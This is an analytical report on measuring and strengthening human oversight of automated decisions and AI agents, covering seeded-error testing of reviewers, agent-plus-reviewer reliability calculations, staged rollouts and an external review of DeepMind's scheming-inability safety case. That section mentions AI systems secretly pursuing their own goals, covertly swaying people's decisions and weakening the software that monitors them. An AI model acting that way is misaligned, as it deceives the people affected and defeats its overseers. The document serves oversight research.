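People can oversee algorithms effectively in some settings. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, made up well for risk scores that were too low. Green's proposal doesn't depend on oversight failing everywhere. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, nobody can assume that it will work in a new one. But the proposal would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a private company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

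Another objection is that human review does more than catch errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain circumstances the form did not cover and hear the reasons from a person who can change the decision. Human review gives people a way to appeal, treats them with dignity, and makes somebody answerable for the result. These are good reasons to keep it even where it catches few errors.

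But these arguments mainly support giving people a proper appeal, with time for someone to consider it, and don't support the claim that a system is safe because an employee approves a decision every 15 seconds. An organisation that defends human review on these grounds can measure how many people manage to appeal, how long they wait, and how often the reviewer changes the decision.

The EDPS agrees with Green that human oversight can't excuse a defective system, but still treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Its examples show why the formal power to override a system isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

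### Checklists and tests

According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the oversight duties in Article 14, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies could use the extra time to find out whether their reviewers catch errors, or they could prepare only the paperwork.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares these two approaches. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has had training, has learned about automation bias, and has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but a reviewer could meet every requirement and still miss most errors. The alternative is to observe reviewers as they monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

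Such tests need people who know how to design experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. The organisation may also have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the approaches, for example by testing reviewers when a checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer even when reviewers are catching no errors. For decisions that can do serious harm, it seems safer to test the reviewers whatever the checklist shows.

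### Hiding known errors among real cases

The EDPS recommends testing people who oversee automated decisions during their normal work, as airports do with baggage screeners. Airport software inserts realistic fake images of threats into the X-ray pictures of bags at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed the threat, and the airport can use the results to plan training. According to the EDPS, this method keeps people alert as well as measuring their performance, but the EDPS gives no figures for how much the inserted images improve detection.

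These inserted images are seeded errors, known failures placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the insurance company's four reviewers read 1,000 drafts a day. For 10 working days, the company hides five faulty drafts among them each day. The reviewers know that the company does this, but not which drafts are seeds. If a reviewer approves a seed, the software holds it back so that no customer receives it.

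Suppose they catch 40 of the 50 seeds. The best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but with only 50 seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The company should report the whole range. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points on either side of the estimate would take about 250 seeds.

The organisation should also report false alarms, because reviewers might catch many seeded drafts only by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd. If they caught 40 seeded drafts but wrongly rejected 2% of the 9,950 others, they raised 199 false alarms.

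With the detection rate, the company can estimate how many real failures its reviewers miss. Suppose that over 100 working days, reviewers catch eight real failures in a random sample of 100,000 drafts. If they catch 80% of failures, the sample probably contained about 10 and they missed two, while if they catch 66%, it probably contained about 12. The count of eight is also uncertain, since it is compatible with a long-run average of about 3.5 to 16 caught failures per 100,000 drafts.

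#### Seeds must resemble real failures

The 80% catch rate applies to real failures only if they are as hard to spot as the seeded ones. Suppose the reviewers caught 29 of 30 seeded wrong payment amounts but only 11 of 20 seeded misread exclusion clauses. If four out of five real failures are misread clauses and the rest are wrong payment amounts, the reviewers will catch only about 63% of real failures.

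The test would be too easy if the company chose seeds only from failures that reviewers caught in the past. It should also include failures that reviewers missed and that came to light another way, such as through a customer's appeal. Even then, the test can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has discovered.

The frequency of seeds matters too, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In this plan, one draft in 200 is a seed, while the system fails about once in 10,000 drafts. Matching the real frequency isn't practical, since the reviewers would need 500 working days to see 50 seeds.

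The company can instead vary how often seeds appear. If reviewers catch 90% of seeds when one draft in 50 is a seed, 80% at one in 200 and 65% at one in 1,000, they probably catch fewer still at one in 10,000. Or it can keep adding seeds permanently, as airports do with threat images. Reviewers then always work under test conditions, so the measured rate is a fairer guide to their ordinary work.

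Permanent seeding might also improve detection. Extra cancerous feedback images did so in Epping and colleagues' experiment, but nobody knows how large the effect would be for insurance claims or an agent's commands.

Reading 50 seeds takes reviewers less than two hours, but writing convincing ones takes longer and requires experts. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting known errors in the output of AI agents, warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to judge employees rather than to help them. Reviewers might also learn to spot seeds instead of real failures, and the detection rate would then rise without making customers any safer.

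Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed seed as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest watching for less direct signs of trouble, such as reviewers spending less time on each case while approving just as many. These signs are easier to collect but ambiguous, because experienced reviewers also get faster. A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. For example, the EDPS reports that in 95% of cases, Spanish police followed the recommendations of an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence.

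### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

A company also has to decide which cases reviewers should see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this from the AI company Scale AI. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), treats the agent and its human reviewers as one system and searches for the cheapest way to run it at a required level of reliability.

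The method was tried on medical audits. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. It gives one of four verdicts, with a confidence level. If the confidence is below a threshold, a person reviews the case. Otherwise, the verdict stands without review.

If the agent keeps a share *c* of cases and gets a share *g* of those right, and reviewers reach the right answer on a share *h* of the cases they receive, then

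reliability = *c* × *g* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agents on 750 cases with known answers and randomly split the cases in half. They used one half to choose each agent's threshold, picking the one that required the least review while reaching the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

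A threshold can suit the first half of the cases by luck, so testing it on new cases matters. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it. The results for four of the agents at a 76% target show how much the amount of review can vary.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound |
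|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence was less reliable at indicating when it was wrong. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four but failed to qualify because the lower bound was below the required level. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because a person would review every case.

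#### The reviewers' success was an assumption

Chatrath and colleagues measured the agents but not their human oversight. No clinicians reviewed the cases. Instead, the researchers assumed that reviewers would reach the right answer 90% of the time, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro has a reliability of exactly 90%.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how much their results depend on it. If reviewers succeed only 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 has to send 41.6% of cases to a person instead of 29.6%, and GPT-5.4 has to send 68.8% instead of 39.2%. They also calculate that the lowest reviewer success rate at which each original threshold would still qualify is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

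An organisation could replace the assumption with a measurement by seeding errors, but this gives only the detection rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts a reviewer catches. Her success rate also counts the correct verdicts she leaves alone. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of the cases it sends to her. If she leaves 95% of the correct verdicts alone and corrects 80% of the wrong ones, her success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 89%. If she corrects only half of the wrong ones, it falls to 77%, which meets Sonnet 5's threshold but not GPT-5.4's.

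The success rate may also change with the threshold, because an agent that sends people only its least confident cases may be sending them the hardest ones. A hospital would therefore need to test its clinicians on the cases the agent would send them, at the pace they would work in practice.

A target of 76% is also low, since it allows almost a quarter of audits to end with a wrong verdict. An insurer deciding whether to refuse urgent surgery would need a much higher target. But if reviewers are right 90% of the time and the agent is no more accurate on the cases it keeps, no threshold can raise reliability above 90%.

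More cases need review when success is defined more strictly. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, though it sometimes still reached the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the share of cases that needed review, averaged across all targets, rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

The main work in using READY is collecting cases with trusted answers. A company also has to run the agent again when it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, but if only the estimate of the reviewers' success changes, it just has to redo the calculation. READY doesn't monitor the system after release, so the company needs another way to detect when the results are out of date.

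### What an outside reviewer found in a safety case

A developer can set out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation.

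Part of this argument relies on human oversight. DeepMind assumes that people who work under a company's normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. It concludes that an AI system under similar oversight would also need exceptional stealth.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence for that assumption. DeepMind labels its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the AI's work, who can stop it or how quickly.

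They also found cases that contradict the assumption. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, the organisation's normal checks let a harmful change through without anyone having to hide it.

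AI systems may be harder to oversee than employees because they work faster and produce more, and because identical copies share the same mistakes. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without the people noticing. AI systems may also help write the software that monitors them, so a fault in the AI could weaken the oversight meant to catch it.

These criticisms show that an outsider could not tell from the safety case whether DeepMind's oversight would work. They don't show that the oversight is weak. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and saw only what it had published, and DeepMind had already listed several of the same problems. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

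Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers describe their oversight in enough detail for others to test it. The description should cover who has access to the system, what the system may do without approval, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that people applied the controls. Developers should also specify how long their argument that the oversight works remains valid and which changes would invalidate it.

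This review took six people about a day a week for three months, which may be too slow for a developer that wants to release a model within weeks. Some details of a developer's security must also stay confidential. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing those details to trusted reviewers and stating publicly that the details exist. Their work shows that an outside review can find gaps, but it didn't test whether such reviews prevent harm.

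### Releasing a system in stages

A company can limit the damage from an untested system by starting small. The insurance company might run its system on 1,000 claims a day for the first 10 working days, and have people read every draft. It would expand to 10,000 a day only if the results were good enough.

An organisation should set the stopping rule before it starts, because managers who have already paid for a system may excuse bad results. For example, the rule could be to stop if reviewers catch four or more failures in the first 10,000 drafts.

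| System's failure rate | Share of failures that reviewers catch | Average number caught | Chance that the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 8 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2 | 14% |

The rule works well if reviewers catch 80% of failures. If they catch only 20%, the company will probably expand a system that fails ten times as often as it should. The company therefore needs a second rule to test the reviewers, such as stopping if they catch fewer than 35 of 50 seeded errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would fail that test only about 3% of the time, while those who catch half or fewer would almost always fail it.

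At $1.25 a draft, reading the first 10,000 drafts costs $12,500. The company must also keep its old process for the other claims, and customers wait longer for any benefits of the new system. A short stage can miss wrongful refusals that surface only on appeal and failures that occur only in another season.

These figures show how a stopping rule would work, but they don't come from companies that have used one. There is still a strong case for releasing to a small group first when a fault would affect everyone at once. CrowdStrike's update would probably have done much less damage if it had gone to a few thousand computers first.

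### Learning from failures that get through

When a failure reaches a customer, the EDPS recommends asking what made it possible for the reviewer to miss it, rather than looking for the reviewer who approved it. If she missed an important alert, for example, investigators should find out how many other alerts she had to deal with and whether she had instructions for responding to it. Otherwise, the company may discipline her and leave the next reviewer with the same workload.

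This would also make it harder for an organisation to shift blame in the way Green describes. But the EDPS offers it as a principle and doesn't measure whether it reduces later failures. A thorough investigation takes staff away from other work and may produce documents that customers can use in court. It can examine only failures that somebody has noticed, so it can't replace seeded errors or random checks.

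Investigators need the power to get things changed. Gaube and colleagues want compliance officers who can demand changes, as well as people who monitor aggregate figures. In a hospital, a compliance officer might use patients' reports to require the developer to retrain a model, whereas the radiologist who reads the scans probably couldn't require this.

### Keeping reviewers skilled and attentive

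Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they remain able to judge it. The evidence that AI use weakens people's skills is mixed, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether regular practice prevents this. The effect on reviewing capacity is easier to estimate. A reviewer at the insurance company who spent four hours a week deciding claims by hand would read 120 fewer drafts, a tenth of her normal workload.

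Training with examples of the system's mistakes has more direct support. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced such failures during training showed less automation bias. Trainers need realistic examples and have to update them as the system changes.

Rotation can mean moving reviewers between tasks so that they don't spend a whole day approving drafts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with compulsory breaks and shared shifts for long or risky work. The EDPS discusses a different kind of rotation, in which auditors or review panels serve for a limited time so that they don't become too close to the organisation they oversee. Both are recommendations that haven't been tested in AI oversight. A company that rotates people has to train more of them, and it may lose the judgement of someone who knows one kind of case very well.

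The company can also make reviewers pause and give a reason before they approve something important. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what evidence would change your mind?" Chatrath and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. But early evidence suggests that people like such systems less, so they may look for ways around the pause.

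Showing reviewers the AI's reasons is less reliable. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In other research, explanations reduced automation bias when the task was hard and people had something to gain from being right. A company should therefore test its explanations on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

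Pausing to write a reason also takes time. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on this for each of 240 drafts a day loses two hours, and she may start pasting in the same sentence every time. If the company asks for reasons only when a draft refuses urgent treatment, writing them for 500 such drafts a day would take the whole team just over four hours in total. The company could then hide faulty refusals among those drafts and compare the share that reviewers catch with and without the pause.
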